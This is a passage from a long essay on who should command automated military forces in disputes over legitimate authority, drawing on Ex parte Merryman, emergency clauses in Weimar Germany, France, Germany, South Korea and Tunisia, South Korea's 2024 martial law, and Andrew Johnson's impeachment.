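The American army has faced this choice before. In April 1861, at the start of the Civil War, a crowd in Baltimore attacked Union troops on their way to Washington, and Marylanders burned railway bridges to keep more from coming. Congress was not in session. President Lincoln authorised the army to suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a court examine one's detention, along the route between Washington and Philadelphia. On 25 May soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland militia officer suspected of helping to destroy the bridges, and locked him in Fort McHenry.

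Merryman's lawyer went to Roger Taney, the Chief Justice, who ordered General George Cadwalader to bring the prisoner to court. Cadwalader sent an aide to refuse politely, citing the president's authority and asking for time to get instructions. Taney then sent a marshal to seize the general for contempt, but the garrison would not let the marshal in. Taney conceded that the marshal could not overpower a fort. In *Ex parte Merryman*, he wrote that only Congress may suspend habeas corpus, because the clause allowing suspension is in the part of the Constitution about Congress. He sent a copy to Lincoln.

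Lincoln didn't release Merryman. In July he defended himself before Congress, asking whether all the laws but one should go unexecuted, and the government itself fall, to avoid breaking that one. His attorney general backed him in a formal opinion, and Congress authorised the suspension of habeas corpus in 1863. By then the army had handed Merryman to the civil authorities, who indicted him for treason but never tried him.

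This case is a good example for defenders of deference. The capital was in danger, Congress could not act at once, and Taney, who had written the proslavery *Dred Scott* decision four years earlier, was not neutral. If Cadwalader had obeyed him, the army might have had to release saboteurs while the bridges were still down. But most legal scholars now think Taney was right that the power to suspend habeas corpus belongs to Congress. If so, the army relied on the president's own view of his authority and obeyed an order he had no authority to give.

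The case was also easier than it could have been, because nobody doubted that Lincoln was president, he explained himself publicly, and the dispute was about detentions, not his hold on office. An automated garrison programmed to defer to the incumbent would have refused the marshal as Cadwalader did, but it would also have refused the marshal if Lincoln had lost an election and stayed in office.

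### When the incumbent is the plotter

The main objection is that the incumbent is a party to the dispute and may have started it. Kais Saied in Tunisia, Pedro Castillo in Peru and Yoon Suk Yeol in South Korea were among the elected presidents who attempted what was widely described as a self-coup between July 2021 and December 2024. Castillo's was Peru's second in about thirty years, after Alberto Fujimori closed its congress in 1992. The army backed Saied and Fujimori, who succeeded. Castillo found no support in the forces and lost office the same day. Yoon's troops entered the parliament building but did not stop the members from voting down his martial law.

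Standard coup statistics can hide the danger of self-coups. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who compiled a widely used list of coups, define a coup as an attempt to unseat the sitting executive, which excludes self-coups. Lists that include them depend heavily on the coder's judgment about whether acts such as packing a court or postponing an election count.

Deference matters only once a dispute has begun, so the fact that most presidents never attempt a self-coup does not show that deference is usually right. Let *q* be the chance that the incumbent is in the wrong in a dispute, *D* the harm of obeying a wrongful incumbent, and *F* the harm of failing to obey a rightful one. Deference does less expected harm than refusing to defer only if *q* × *D* is smaller than (1 − *q*) × *F*, which means that *q* must be below *F*/(*D* + *F*). If obeying a usurper is nine times as bad as briefly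 ignoring a legitimate president, *q* must be below 10%.

Suppose that in 1,000 presidential terms, the president attempts a self-coup in 10 and an honest president faces a baseless challenge in 40. These numbers are invented but not absurd. Only 1% of the presidents are plotters, but they account for 10 of the 50 disputes, so *q* is 20% and deference fails the test. Deference would also raise *q*, because it discourages baseless challenges, which is one of its merits, and encourages plotters, who know the forces will obey them.

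*F* also varies, from enormous when the country is under attack to small when the order is to clear a square of protesters. Hamilton's argument from emergencies therefore supports deference much more strongly for defence against a foreign attack than for operations at home. A designer could let the incumbent's standing orders cover foreign attacks and require outside confirmation for domestic operations. An incumbent would then want to label his opponents foreign agents, so the boundary should depend on something he can't easily relabel, such as whether the forces are operating on national territory.

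### A president who can direct the whole branch

The theory of the unitary executive holds that the Constitution gives the president control over everyone in the executive branch, including the power to remove them. Allies of American presidents have long argued for this theory, but in practice no president could exercise that much control. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, recalls from his time as a Justice Department lawyer that officials had great autonomy, mostly because nobody can supervise millions of employees.

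Rozenshtein argues that AI could remove that limit. If AI systems make or check decisions throughout the branch, a president can build his preferences into them instead of persuading officials, and the systems act for him in every office. Rozenshtein adds that outsiders may be unable to check such systems, because their reasoning is opaque and official secrecy hides them. The president's own AI might also assess the threats that justify his emergency powers. Rozenshtein thinks nearly all of this fits within current constitutional doctrine, but that is a prediction about how judges will rule.

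Plotters have always had to allow for officers and officials who might stall or refuse. Deferring to the incumbent may work tolerably with such people in the chain of command but be much more dangerous without them.

The Pentagon's plans also concentrate control. Vincent reports that the team planning the Autonomous Warfare Command aims to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and that if Congress does not pass the legislation the team wants, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs a statute. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says instead that the president may create the command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, though the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander and some budget powers might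 need legislation. If that is right, a president could put most of the country's robots under one headquarters before Congress had voted on the structure.

### Elections and impeachment

Posner and Vermeule would reply that voters and Congress can still punish a president who abuses this control. Lincoln's conduct supports this. Three years after *Merryman*, he faced re-election in the middle of the war. He had a million soldiers and a contested record on civil liberties, yet he accepted that an election could remove him. In August 1864, expecting to lose, he wrote a private memorandum committing himself to cooperate with the president-elect before the inauguration, and had his cabinet sign it unread.

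The reply is much weaker when the election result itself is disputed. An election can restrain the incumbent only if the forces stop obeying him when he loses. If they obey him until someone proves that another person has won, the restraint depends on what counts as proof. If proof requires the incumbent to concede, he can keep command by refusing. If it requires a certificate from the electoral authority, then that authority decides who commands, and until it reports, the incumbent commands forces that could seize the ballots or stop it from meeting.

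Impeachment is too slow to close that gap and may not get enough votes. The House can impeach by a simple majority, but conviction needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which has never convicted a president. After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, the House impeached President Trump within a week. The Senate did not vote until 13 February, more than three weeks after he left office, and fell ten votes short of convicting him. Even after a conviction, a president would lose command only if the forces recognised the verdict.

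The rest of Posner and Vermeule's case relies on evidence from states where a president had to win the cooperation of human soldiers and officials. Automation weakens that restraint and leaves public opinion, which has limited power over an incumbent who no longer needs votes. Their argument that presidents can bind themselves is stronger. A president who intends to leave on time loses little by agreeing, early in the term, that the forces will follow an outside certificate, and one who refuses gives everyone a reason to look more closely.

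American law already rejects open-ended deference. Under the Twentieth Amendment, the president's term ends at noon on 20 January, with no exception for an unresolved count. In a force built to follow that rule, the incumbent's credentials would expire at noon even if no successor had enrolled, and the incumbent would have no way to postpone the expiry. The force would then take orders from whoever is next under the law of succession.

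## Who may declare an emergency, and who may end it

Emergencies are easier to dispute than the end of a fixed term, because someone has to judge whether an emergency exists, and that person is often the leader who wants the extra powers. Most constitutions have an emergency clause that lists these powers and specifies who may declare an emergency, who may use the powers and who may end the emergency. These clauses try to divide decisions that Schmitt thought one sovereign had to make.

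*Legal and Extralegal Emergencies*, a survey of the main national traditions, describes two camps. Extralegalists argue that a government must act outside the law in a grave crisis. Legalists argue that the law can cover a crisis, and they usually write limited emergency powers into the constitution. The limits hold only if the person using the powers can't also control when the emergency starts and ends.

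### One body to declare, another to act

*The law of the exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) sorts emergency powers partly by whether the same person declares the emergency and uses the powers. Its model for separating the two roles is the Roman dictatorship. The senate judged that the republic was in danger, and a consul named a dictator, who served for at most six months and had no say in whether there was an emergency. Under the French constitution, the president both makes that judgment and uses the powers.

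In Britain and the United States, the legislature has mostly instead passed ordinary statutes that temporarily give the executive extra powers. The constitution stays in force throughout, and the courts can review what the executive does under these statutes.

Separating the power to declare an emergency from the powers it grants makes the declarer more independent, but it slows the declaration, and an attacker may be able to stop a senate from meeting at all. It also doesn't settle how the emergency ends. Rome used a time limit, which suits a short war better than a long one.

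### Four clauses compared

| Clause | Who declares | Who can end it | Military command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weimar Germany, Article 48 (1919) | The president, with a minister's countersignature | The president, who must repeal his measures if the Reichstag demands it | Stays with the president |
| France, Article 16 (1958) | The president, after consulting the prime minister, the heads of both houses and the Constitutional Council | The president; the Council gives a public opinion, on request after 30 days and without one after 60 | Stays with the president |
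| Germany, Articles 115a and 115b (1968) | The Bundestag by two-thirds, with the consent of the Bundesrat | The Bundestag, with the consent of the Bundesrat | Moves from the defence minister to the chancellor |
| South Korea, Article 77 (1987) | The president, after the cabinet has deliberated | The president, who must comply if a majority of all Assembly members demands it | Stays with the president, who appoints a martial law commander |

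A legislature's power to end an emergency does little if the person it restrains can dissolve the legislature. The Weimar constitution gave the Reichstag a strong power to end emergency measures. In July 1930 the Reichstag used it to demand the repeal of decrees that President Hindenburg had issued to force through a budget. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day, under another article, and reissued the decrees in revised form about a week later. In the September election, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107.

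The French constitution closes that gap. While the president uses Article 16, parliament sits as of right and he can't dissolve the National Assembly. But parliament can't vote to end the emergency. Only Charles de Gaulle has used the article. He invoked it on 23 April 1961, after generals opposed to Algerian independence seized Algiers. Their revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until 29 September.

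A 2008 amendment to the French constitution lets the Constitutional Council review the president's use of emergency powers. After 30 days, the head of either house, 60 deputies or 60 senators may ask the Council whether the conditions for the emergency still exist. After 60 days the Council examines the question without a request, and it may do so again at any time. Its opinion is public but doesn't bind the president. An adverse opinion might shame a president who cares about his reputation, but it would not change what an automated force does unless the force's designers had decided that such an opinion withdraws some of the president's authority. Even then, no one could request an opinion during the first 30 days.

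In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared emergency clauses using an index of six central elements, the Indicator of Emergency Powers. They then used cluster analysis, which groups similar cases, and found that constitutions fall into six well-defined clusters. This suggests that drafters tend to adopt one of a few packages of features rather than combine them freely.

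Bjørnskov and Voigt designed the index partly to study when governments declare emergencies. In later work on natural disasters, they found that after disasters of similar severity, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They thought the most likely explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. This is a correlation, and badly run countries might both adopt such constitutions and handle disasters badly. Still, it gives anyone designing emergency rules reason to doubt that a leader who declares an emergency is mainly responding to one.

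### South Korea, 3–4 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December. Article 77 allows this in war, armed conflict or a similar national emergency. *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* (Rising and Kim, 2024) reports that Yoon cited a threat from North Korean communist forces and accused the opposition, without direct evidence, of sympathising with them. The opposition held a majority in the National Assembly and had been impeaching his officials and cutting his budget.

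*Martial law proclamation by the Martial Law Commander, Army General Park An-Soo* (Park, 2024) prohibited all political activity from 11 p.m., including that of the National Assembly. In this clear case of a disputed emergency, President Yoon's commander had banned the body that could end the emergency, although nothing in South Korean law lets a president suspend the Assembly.

The Speaker called members to the chamber at about 11 p.m. Police closed the entrances, and the Speaker and the opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung, climbed fences to get in. Soldiers were coming by helicopter, but the command responsible for Seoul's airspace delayed them for 43 minutes because nobody would tell it what the flights were for. After midnight the soldiers broke windows to enter the building, while staff blocked the corridors with furniture and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers.

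Yoon was trying to prevent a quorum. According to *Full English Translation of the Constitutional Court's Ruling on the Impeachment*, an unofficial translation by the blogger cafebluecafe, he told commanders that the quorum seemed not to have been met and ordered them to "break down the door and drag them out". The head of the special forces told his men not to enter the chamber. At 1:02 a.m., 190 of the 300 members voted unanimously to demand an end to martial law. The motion needed 151 votes, so it would have failed if the cordon had kept out 40 of those who voted.

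The troops complied much faster than the president. Soldiers cut the power to part of the building a few minutes after the vote, but others were already preparing to leave, and the Speaker's office later said all the troops had left by 1:18. According to The Korea Times' *Timeline* (2025), Yoon announced the end of martial law at 4:27, almost three and a half hours after the vote, and his cabinet approved it a few minutes later. Prosecutors allege that between the vote and the announcement he told a commander to carry on, saying he could declare martial law two or three more times.

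During those hours it was unclear whether martial law was in force. The Speaker declared it void, but the defence ministry said it would continue until the president ended it. Under Article 77, the president "shall" lift martial law when a majority of all members demands it, but the text doesn't settle what happens if he refuses.

The Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court* describes a 1955 case in which a defendant convicted by a military court argued that martial law had lapsed on its own, because the Assembly had demanded its end and a reasonable time had passed. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that such a demand takes effect only when the president carries it out. The ruling may no longer apply, since the constitution had no clause on the matter until 1962. But the Martial Law Act still requires the cabinet to deliberate before the president lifts martial law, which suggests that he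 must act to end it.

The soldiers who left at 1:18 didn't need to decide whether martial law had legally ended. They could see that the Assembly had voted and that the country was watching. An automated force would have needed a rule in advance. If the rule were that martial law ends when the president ends it, the machines would have spent the rest of the night under a commander who was still trying to defeat the vote. They would have withdrawn at once under a rule that it ends when the Speaker certifies 151 votes. The second rule is clearly better for automated forces, and the legislature could write it into the statute in one sentence.

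In July 2025 the Assembly voted to change the law, barring security forces from obstructing members and from entering the building without the Speaker's approval. A machine could easily apply the ban on entry, because it depends on location and permission, not on whether the emergency is real. But neither rule helps if members can't reach the building. The Constitutional Court attributed the Assembly's quick vote to lift martial law in December 2024 to citizens' resistance and to the restraint of the soldiers and police. If machines had sealed every gate at 11 p.m. that night, too few members might have been inside to use the Assembly's power to end martial law.

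### What the Korean courts have decided

Martial law ended on 4 December, but Yoon remained commander-in-chief for ten more days. The first impeachment motion failed on 7 December because most of his party boycotted the vote. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, with 204 votes when it needed 200, and his powers were suspended that evening.

The Constitutional Court took up the case the same day and held eleven hearings between 14 January and 25 February 2025, according to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. On 4 April, 111 days after accepting the case, it removed President Yoon from office. I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* describes a 114-page decision in which the eight judges were unanimous on the merits.

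Yoon's lawyers argued, in effect, Schmitt's position that declaring martial law is a high political act no court can review. The court held that it could review the declaration even if making one requires political judgment, and it examined his reasons one by one. Only two impeachment trials were pending when he declared martial law. The bills he objected to had not taken effect, and the budget cuts had passed a committee but not the full Assembly. He could have answered all of this with vetoes or in court. Suspicions of election fraud did not amount to an emergency either. The judges thus treated the existence of an emergency as partly a question of fact, which someone other than the president can check.

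The criminal courts have moved more slowly. In February 2026 a trial court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection, and an appeals court is due to rule on 26 January 2027. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate sentence against him for denying cabinet members their right to deliberate, falsifying the proclamation to hide this, and using presidential guards to resist arrest. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) gives that sentence as seven years, but KSL's later *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* gives it as eight.

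On 19 November 2026 South Korea's Supreme Court held that the declaration of martial law was unconstitutional and illegal, according to News' *South Korea's top court overturns ex-Premier Han's 15-year prison sentence* (2026). The case concerned former prime minister Han Duck-soo, whom prosecutors accused of calling a cabinet meeting to make the declaration look proper. The judges voted 9–3 to send his conviction back to the appeals court but accepted findings against him on other charges.

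Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case* reports the majority's view that a cabinet meeting could not have constrained Yoon. He waited for a quorum and then went straight on television. A machine that checked only whether the cabinet had met would have accepted the declaration. Requiring ministers' signatures would have blocked it that night, because the prime minister and the ministers concerned had not countersigned. But the president appoints the ministers, so a president who planned a power grab further ahead would appoint people willing to sign.

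The Constitutional Court could also easily have been left unable to act. Three of its nine seats were vacant when the impeachment case arrived, and I-CONnect's *Symposium on South Korea's Martial Law Declaration Part 1* calls the appointment of judges a critical precondition of the trial. Han, by then acting president, refused to appoint three judges the Assembly had approved. The Assembly impeached him too, and his successor appointed two of the three.

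### Tunisia and the missing court

Tunisia never filled the vacancies on the Constitutional Court, which was meant to review emergencies under the 2014 constitution. Article 80 let the president take exceptional measures against an imminent danger that prevented the state from functioning normally. He had to consult the prime minister and the speaker of parliament, and he could not dissolve parliament, which was to remain in continuous session. After 30 days, the speaker or 30 members of parliament could ask the court whether the emergency still existed, and the court had 15 days to answer.

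This was a stronger review than the French one. But the constitution required the court to exist within a year of the 2014 elections, and seven years after those elections it still didn't. Parliament had to elect four of its twelve judges by a two-thirds majority before the judicial council and the president chose four each. The parties kept blocking one another's candidates, and parliament elected only one. In the spring of 2021 it passed a bill to lower the required majority. President Kais Saied refused to sign, saying the deadline for creating the court had long passed.

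On 25 July 2021, after protests over the economy and the pandemic, Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, invoked Article 80 of the constitution. He dismissed the prime minister, suspended parliament for 30 days and lifted its members' immunity. Army vehicles blocked the parliament's gates, and soldiers turned away the speaker, Rached Ghannouchi, who denied that Saied had consulted him. The suspension was hard to reconcile with Article 80, which required parliament to stay in session, but there was no court that could rule on the question with authority.

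When the 30 days ran out in August, Saied extended the measures indefinitely. In September he gave himself the power to legislate by decree. In March 2022 more than a hundred members of parliament met online and voted to cancel the measures. Saied dissolved parliament the same day. He then had a new constitution approved in a referendum that July.

It is unclear how much a working court would have changed. Nobody could have asked it to rule until 30 days after the suspension, and by then the army and much of the public had sided with President Saied. But a ruling would have given officers a legal reason to reconsider, and the prospect of one might have made Saied more cautious. The Assembly's vote in Seoul gave soldiers such a reason because they recognised the Assembly's authority.

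The Tunisian clause also had the wrong default. If nobody reviewed the emergency, it continued, so the president gained from the court's absence and had little reason to help create it. If an automated force were instead built to stop following emergency orders on day 30 unless the court renewed them, a president would want the court to exist. His opponents might not, because its absence would end his powers, and a real war could last longer than 30 days. To limit these risks, the rule could let a large majority of parliament renew the powers if the court had too few judges. Any default gives someone a reason to sabotage the reviewer, but if powers lapse by default, the burden falls on the person who holds them.

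### The German transfer as a rule for machines

Articles 115a and 115b of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), added in 1968, come closest to a rule that a machine could apply. In peacetime the defence minister commands the armed forces. Command passes to the chancellor once Germany promulgates a state of defence, meaning that an armed attack on its territory has begun or is imminent. Germany has never used the procedure, so there is no record of how it works in practice.

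In the ordinary case a machine would need these inputs:

- an application from the federal government;
- a Bundestag vote of two-thirds of those voting, including at least a majority of all members (316 of the current 630);
- the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the states;
- promulgation by the federal president in the Federal Law Gazette;
- the identity of the chancellor.

A leader would struggle to dispute the votes, because both houses take them in public and the presiding officers can sign them. It would also be fairly hard to dispute who is chancellor, because the Bundestag elects chancellors and can remove one only by electing a successor.

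Promulgation is more vulnerable. The Gazette has been electronic since 2023, so a machine could read it directly, but an office under the justice ministry publishes it. If the Gazette can't appear in time, the Basic Law allows promulgation "in another manner" without specifying one, so designers would have to choose. If a broadcast counted, whoever controlled the studio could announce a transfer of command.

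The conditions for using the fallback procedures are the easiest to dispute. If the situation demands immediate action and "insurmountable obstacles" stop the Bundestag from meeting in time, a Joint Committee of 48 members of the two houses may decide in its place. It too needs two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of its members, so as few as 25 people could transfer command. Article 115a doesn't say who certifies the obstacles, and the government could create some of them by closing airports or reporting a communications failure. Committee members can't belong to the government, which is a partial safeguard.

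If an attack is under way and none of these bodies can act at once, the constitution treats the state of defence as promulgated from the moment the attack began, without anyone having to decide. That made sense in 1968, when the drafters feared a Soviet strike that would destroy the government in Bonn. For automated forces, the rule makes command depend on sensor readings or intelligence reports, and the government controls much of both. Drones of unknown origin over an airbase, or explosions at a port, might be an armed attack or sabotage. A chancellor could claim they were an armed attack, and because the rule applies only when the other bodies cannot act, none of them could contradict him.

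The German rule limits the damage because command passes only from the defence minister to the chancellor, who already chooses the minister and can have him dismissed. A chancellor who wants control of the army therefore gains little from a false alarm. He gains more from the delay to elections, because a Bundestag whose term expires during a state of defence continues until six months after the emergency ends. A machine could reasonably accept the chancellor's command provisionally on weak evidence of an attack, for operations against forces coming from outside, and require a signed vote before acting on his orders for any other operation. The provisional transfer could lapse if neither the Bundestag nor the Joint Committee confirmed it within a few days. The Basic Law contains no such deadline, so Germany would have to amend it.

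Germany's constitution deliberately makes a state of defence easier to end than to start. An ordinary majority of the Bundestag can end it with the Bundesrat's consent, and nobody may dissolve the Bundestag while it lasts. The federal president must promulgate the decision, so a single official could delay it, as Yoon delayed lifting martial law in Seoul. But the federal president doesn't command the forces and would gain no power by delaying.

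## Letting the legislature decide

Germany lets its parliament decide when command changes hands in a war. A country could go further and let its legislature settle every command dispute, including who holds the commanding office and whether a particular order is valid.

There is a strong case for letting the legislature decide. Voters choose its members, so its ruling has a better claim to public consent than a general's or a judge's. Its size makes it hard to capture. A plotter who needs 151 of 300 votes has to win over scores of people from more than one party, and any of them might go to the press. Members usually vote in public and by name, so soldiers, citizens and software can check the result. Most legislatures already fund the forces, write the laws that govern them and have some power to remove the person in command.

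Legislators have friends among the claimants, but most legislators gain no office by their vote, since a member who votes to remove the president doesn't become president.

### What a legislature can do about command

A legislature can change who commands the armed forces by removing the president. Impeachment, the American method, is slow. Under Peru's constitution, Congress can declare the presidency vacant for "permanent moral incapacity", which in practice has covered any grounds that two-thirds of its members accept. A vacancy vote can be finished in an afternoon, but it protects a president from a hostile majority much less than impeachment does.

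A legislature can also cut off money. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so that a president can't keep one indefinitely against Congress's wishes. Automation weakens this tool, because unpaid soldiers go home but machines already in the field keep working until they need parts, power or ammunition. Refusing to fund a system before anyone builds it would work better than cutting off its funding afterwards.

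The third tool is a statute that sets conditions on orders. *Can Congress Bar Fully Autonomous Nuclear Command and Control?* (Deeks and Waxman, 2023) gives several American examples. Congress has made troop withdrawals from South Korea depend on a certification by the defence secretary. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 originally put nuclear weapons in the custody of a civilian commission, which could hand them over to the military only if the president directed it to. A similar law for automated forces might have an agency outside the defence ministry hold the credentials that the machines accept.

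### How far Congress can reach

The constitutional dispute is over how far such statutes can go before they take away the president's command. Senators argued about this in 1862, when they debated the Second Confiscation Act, which directed President Lincoln to seize rebel property. Orville Browning argued that because Congress couldn't direct an army's movements in the field, it couldn't order confiscation either, and could only keep the army or disband it. Jacob Howard rejected Browning's premise. On that theory, he said, Congress could only watch if a president launched a ruinous expedition or surrendered on terms meant to help the enemy. Howard agreed that it would be absurd for Congress to manage battles routinely, but thought it could step in to prevent a disaster.

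Browning urged Lincoln to veto the act, but Lincoln signed it after Congress softened it. Barron and Lederman (2008), in *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb*, found no executive official who claimed during the debate that the act interfered with the president's war powers.

Browning's view gained more support after the war. In 1866 Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote in a separate opinion in *Ex parte Milligan* that Congress may not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". The remark wasn't needed to decide the case, but the Justice Department under George W. Bush made it central to its defence of presidential power.

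Barron and Lederman think Congress can regulate far more than Chase allowed, but they accept one firm limit, which they call superintendence. The president must control discretionary decisions about how to use the forces, and Congress can't give anyone else command authority that supersedes his. On that view, a ban on armed robots in cities during elections would probably stand, but a statute requiring the robots to obey the Speaker of the House whenever the Speaker and the president disagree would almost certainly be void.

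Mansour, in *Congressional Authority to Regulate Military Operations* (2026), argues that Congress may write rules of engagement, the directives that govern when forces may fight, into statute. But Mansour thinks this power is weaker in practice than in theory, because presidents interpret the Constitution for themselves and their broad readings have usually prevailed. Those readings prevailed partly because soldiers followed them. If a statute's limits were built into the software of automated forces, a president would also have to get the software changed. That would hinder him unless his own department controlled the updates.

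The same argument arises over autonomous nuclear launch. In 2023 Senator Edward Markey and three colleagues drafted a bill to ban federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon, or choosing its targets, with an autonomous system that lacks meaningful human control. The ban would apply even after an enemy had struck first. Deeks and Waxman expect the executive branch to object that the choice of weapon is a tactical decision for the president. They also expect it to argue that presidents have long claimed the right to choose who performs each command function, and that the chosen actor need not be human.

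Supporters could reply that the bill protects the president's command by stopping a machine from deciding in his place. Deeks and Waxman think claims of exclusive presidential power over tactics are often overstated, and that Congress would have a stronger case if it refused to fund developing such a system. They also predict that the dispute would never be clearly settled, because a president could sign the bill while stating that he would apply it only as far as his own powers allowed. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress enacted a milder measure, a statement of policy that AI should not undermine the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

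### Two secretaries of war

Congress once tried to control the chain of command directly. By 1867 the Republican majority was in open conflict with President Andrew Johnson over how to govern the defeated South, a task carried out mainly through the army. In March it attached the Command of the Army Act to the army's funding bill. Osborne explains in a note for Dickinson College's House Divided project that Johnson could not risk vetoing the funding, so he signed under protest.

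The Command of the Army Act of 1867 required President Andrew Johnson and the secretary of war to issue all orders on military operations through the General of the Army, Ulysses S. Grant. Johnson could not remove or suspend Grant without the Senate's approval. Any order sent another way was void, and an officer who knowingly transmitted or obeyed one could go to prison.

Senator George Edmunds defended the act by arguing that it left Johnson free to give any order he liked and only fixed the route his orders took. Barron and Lederman think Johnson was probably right that the act was unconstitutional. In practice it put Grant at the top of the chain of command, because every order had to pass through him and Johnson could not remove him if he declined to pass one on.

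Congress had also passed the Tenure of Office Act, which barred the president from removing certain officials without the Senate's consent. Johnson wanted to remove his secretary of war, Edwin Stanton, who sided with Congress. He suspended Stanton in August 1867, but the Senate rejected the suspension and Stanton returned. On 21 February 1868 Johnson's *Executive Order* dismissed Stanton anyway and ordered him to hand everything over to the acting secretary, Lorenzo Thomas, the army's adjutant general.

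Thomas came to claim the office the next day. According to a witness's notes in Ross's *History of the Impeachment of Andrew Johnson*, Stanton refused to leave and ordered Thomas back to his own desk. Thomas crossed the hall and began giving orders to two generals, Schriver and Townsend. Stanton followed him in and told them not to obey. According to testimony in Famous Trials' *Witnesses for the Managers*, Thomas told Stanton he would obey the president's orders, not Stanton's. Thomas had already told a reporter that he would ask Grant for troops if Stanton still refused to leave on Monday, and that he didn't see how Grant could turn him down.

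Johnson also sent for General William Emory, who commanded the troops around Washington, and told him that the law routing orders through Grant was unconstitutional. Emory testified at the trial that he replied that officers had taken legal advice and thought the law bound them whether or not it was constitutional. The House treated the conversation as an attempt to make Emory take orders that bypassed Grant, and made it the ninth charge against Johnson (reproduced in the National Park Service's *Article IX*). The evidence was thin, and Barron and Lederman note that a dozen Republican senators were inclined to vote against that charge.

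Emory's answer is the best evidence in the record for letting a legislature decide. Congress had settled the question a year earlier in a public act, which the army had circulated as a general order, so Emory didn't have to interpret the constitution on his own in a private meeting with the president. But Congress achieved that clarity by taking a power from the president that it probably had no constitutional authority to take, and an automated force built to follow the same act would have applied it as firmly as Emory did.

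The House impeached Johnson on Monday, 24 February, by 126 votes to 47, and Thomas never got his troops. Stanton stayed in the building for weeks. In May the Senate voted 35 to 19 to convict, one vote short of two-thirds, and Stanton left on 26 May, 95 days after the order dismissing him. Congress dropped the rule on Grant once Johnson was out of office.

### Moscow, Caracas and Lima

In 1868, nobody seriously proposed that troops fight over the War Department. In three more recent standoffs, a legislature claimed to have taken command away from a president who resisted.

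| | Russia, 1993 | Venezuela, from 2019 | Peru, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the legislature decided | President Yeltsin's powers had ended and the vice-president was acting president | President Maduro was a usurper, and the Assembly's president could act in his place | The presidency was vacant and the vice-president succeeded |
| Vote | 638 members attended; the quorum was 689 | The opposition majority, elected with 112 of 167 seats | 101 to 6, with 10 abstentions; 87 of 130 needed |
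| Who obeyed | A few officers and armed volunteers | Some deserters, but none of the high command | The police, the armed forces and the ministries |
| How long it took | 13 days, ending in an assault on parliament | Almost four years, without success | About two hours from the president's speech to the vote |

On 21 September 1993, President Boris Yeltsin of Russia issued a decree dissolving the legislature and called new elections. Under the constitution then in force, a president who used his powers to dissolve an elected body lost them at once. The Constitutional Court ruled against him that night, and the smaller standing parliament, the Supreme Soviet, swore in Vice-President Alexander Rutskoi as acting president. Rutskoi named his own ministers of defence, security and the interior, so Russia had two of each. The full Congress of People's Deputies met two days later to confirm Yeltsin's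 removal but was 51 members short of a quorum.

Yeltsin had won a vote of confidence in a referendum that April, while voters had elected the deputies in 1990, under Soviet rule. He offered deputies money and the right to keep their Moscow flats if they left parliament. The army moved reluctantly, and Yeltsin later recalled that his defence minister, Pavel Grachev, wanted a written order to use tanks. On 4 October, after parliament's supporters had attacked the mayor's office and the television centre, tanks shelled the parliament building. The official death toll for the whole crisis was about 150.

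Automated forces would have behaved differently depending on which Russian rule their designers had picked. If they had followed the clause on dissolution, they would have stopped obeying Yeltsin when he signed the decree. If they had waited for a valid vote of the Congress, they would have ignored everything his opponents did.

In Venezuela, the opposition-led National Assembly refused to recognise Nicolás Maduro's second term, which began on 10 January 2019 after an election it considered fraudulent. The Supreme Tribunal, loyal to Maduro, had treated the Assembly's acts as void since 2016, and a rival Constituent Assembly had been making law since 2017. On 23 January, the National Assembly's president, Juan Guaidó, declared himself acting president under a constitutional clause on presidential vacancies. Many foreign governments recognised him, but the defence minister backed Maduro the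 next day. An uprising on 30 April drew few troops, and in December 2022 the opposition legislators voted 72 to 29 to end Guaidó's interim government.

Guaidó's legal claim was also more open to dispute than the Assembly's majority suggests. The clause lists specific kinds of vacancy, such as death and abandonment of office, and a fraudulent election isn't among them. It also calls for a new election within 30 days, which Guaidó had no way to hold.

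Peru's Congress had planned to vote on removing President Pedro Castillo on the afternoon of 7 December 2022. Shortly before noon he announced that he was dissolving Congress and would rule by decree. The constitution let him dissolve it only after it had rejected two cabinets, and it had not rejected two. The armed forces and police said they would not support acts against the constitution. Congress brought its vote forward and removed Castillo, and his own escort detained him on his way to the Mexican embassy. Vice-President Dina Boluarte took the oath that afternoon.

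In all of these cases, the legislature's decision took effect if the commanders accepted it and not otherwise. In September 2019, Peru's Congress suspended President Martín Vizcarra after he dissolved it, and swore in his vice-president. The heads of the forces appeared beside Vizcarra that evening, and the vice-president gave up within a day. Peru's top court later upheld the dissolution. When Congress won in 2022, its large vote, which met the threshold, probably made it easier for the commanders to accept the decision, though there are too few cases to tell how much.

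Automation strengthens the case for letting the legislature decide. The legislatures in Moscow and Caracas had trouble getting anyone to carry out their votes. A system that took a valid vote as an input would remove that problem, so a plotter would have to attack the vote itself.

### How to stop a legislature from deciding

A president can most plainly stop the legislature from deciding by dissolving it. France bars dissolution while the president uses emergency powers, and Russia's clause went further, ending the authority of a president who dissolved the legislature. Peru's Permanent Commission of Congress cannot be dissolved. A small committee of that kind, chosen in proportion to party strength at the start of each term, can meet within hours and could suspend a doubtful order until the full house convened. But a committee of 30 is easier to capture than a chamber of 300, so it makes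 sense to limit it to pausing or extending orders for a few days.

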